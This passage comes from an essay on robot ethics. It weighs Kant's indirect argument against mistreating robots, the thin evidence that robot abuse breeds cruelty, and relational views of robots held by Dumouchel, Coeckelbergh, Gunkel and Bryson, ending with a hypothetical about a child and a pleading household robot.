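The argument suits the constraint view because it protects a value people already hold and doesn't depend on claiming that robots feel, have standing or take part in social life. A parent can tell a child to stop kicking the robot for the sake of the child's little brother. Several participants in the video experiment reasoned the same way, including one who feared that people who mistreat humanoid robots "may treat an animal or another person poorly".

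There is little evidence that mistreating robots makes people crueller. The participants believed that it does, but they were not reporting something they had observed. Even if people who kick robots turned out to be crueller than average, their cruelty might explain the kicking. Decades of research have not established that violent video games lead players to serious violence. The result could be different for robots, because a robot has a body and the user's blows are real, but finding out would require a study that followed people over months. The study would also have to consider whether some people work off their anger on a machine and are gentler afterwards.

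A robot can train people in cruelty only if it resembles a victim, so the simplest precaution might be to stop building robots that whimper, rather than to protect the ones that do. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the argument to protect robots. It would be the kind of limit on design that the EPSRC group had in mind.

Kant's argument also doesn't depend on whether the robot has been wronged, which some people will find unsatisfying. If engineers ever built a robot that could suffer, the main reason not to hurt it would be its suffering, and the effect on the person's habits would be secondary. Most people now think this about animals. Nobody has reason to suspect that robots like Robovie suffer, so Kant's indirect argument may be the only one against mistreating them.

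### Partners without rights

Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that debates about robot rights are "meaningless". Like Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, he worries that these debates are a distraction. Yet he has argued for years that people can have genuine relations with robots. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also start from relations, and they think philosophers must keep the question of robots' moral standing open.

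It is too strong to call the question of robot rights meaningless. If a parliament considered a law giving robots a right to continued operation, the debate would have a clear meaning, and large sums of money would depend on it. Gunkel could add that deciding who counts morally is a political act, as the history of slavery shows. But Dumouchel can still make the more modest claim that, for present robots, rights are the wrong question to start with, and that people should ask who profits from a robot that begs for its life.

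His position is at least consistent, because calling a robot a partner implies nothing about what people owe it. Many of the children in Seattle seem to have had no difficulty combining the two ideas, since they would have trusted Robovie with a secret and also let somebody sell the robot.

The disagreement makes only a limited difference to how people should treat the robots they now have. Suppose a six-year-old shuts a household robot in a cupboard while it pleads to come out. Bryson would blame the company that made it plead. Someone who follows Kant would worry that the child is learning to ignore pleading, and Dumouchel might ask what kind of game the child, the robot and the rest of the family were now playing. All of them could agree that a parent should open the cupboard and talk to the child, and that the company should change the software. They would disagree if the child asked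 whether to say sorry to the robot. A parent who takes Coeckelbergh's approach would not rule out an apology, whereas Bryson would want the child to know that there was nobody to apologise to.
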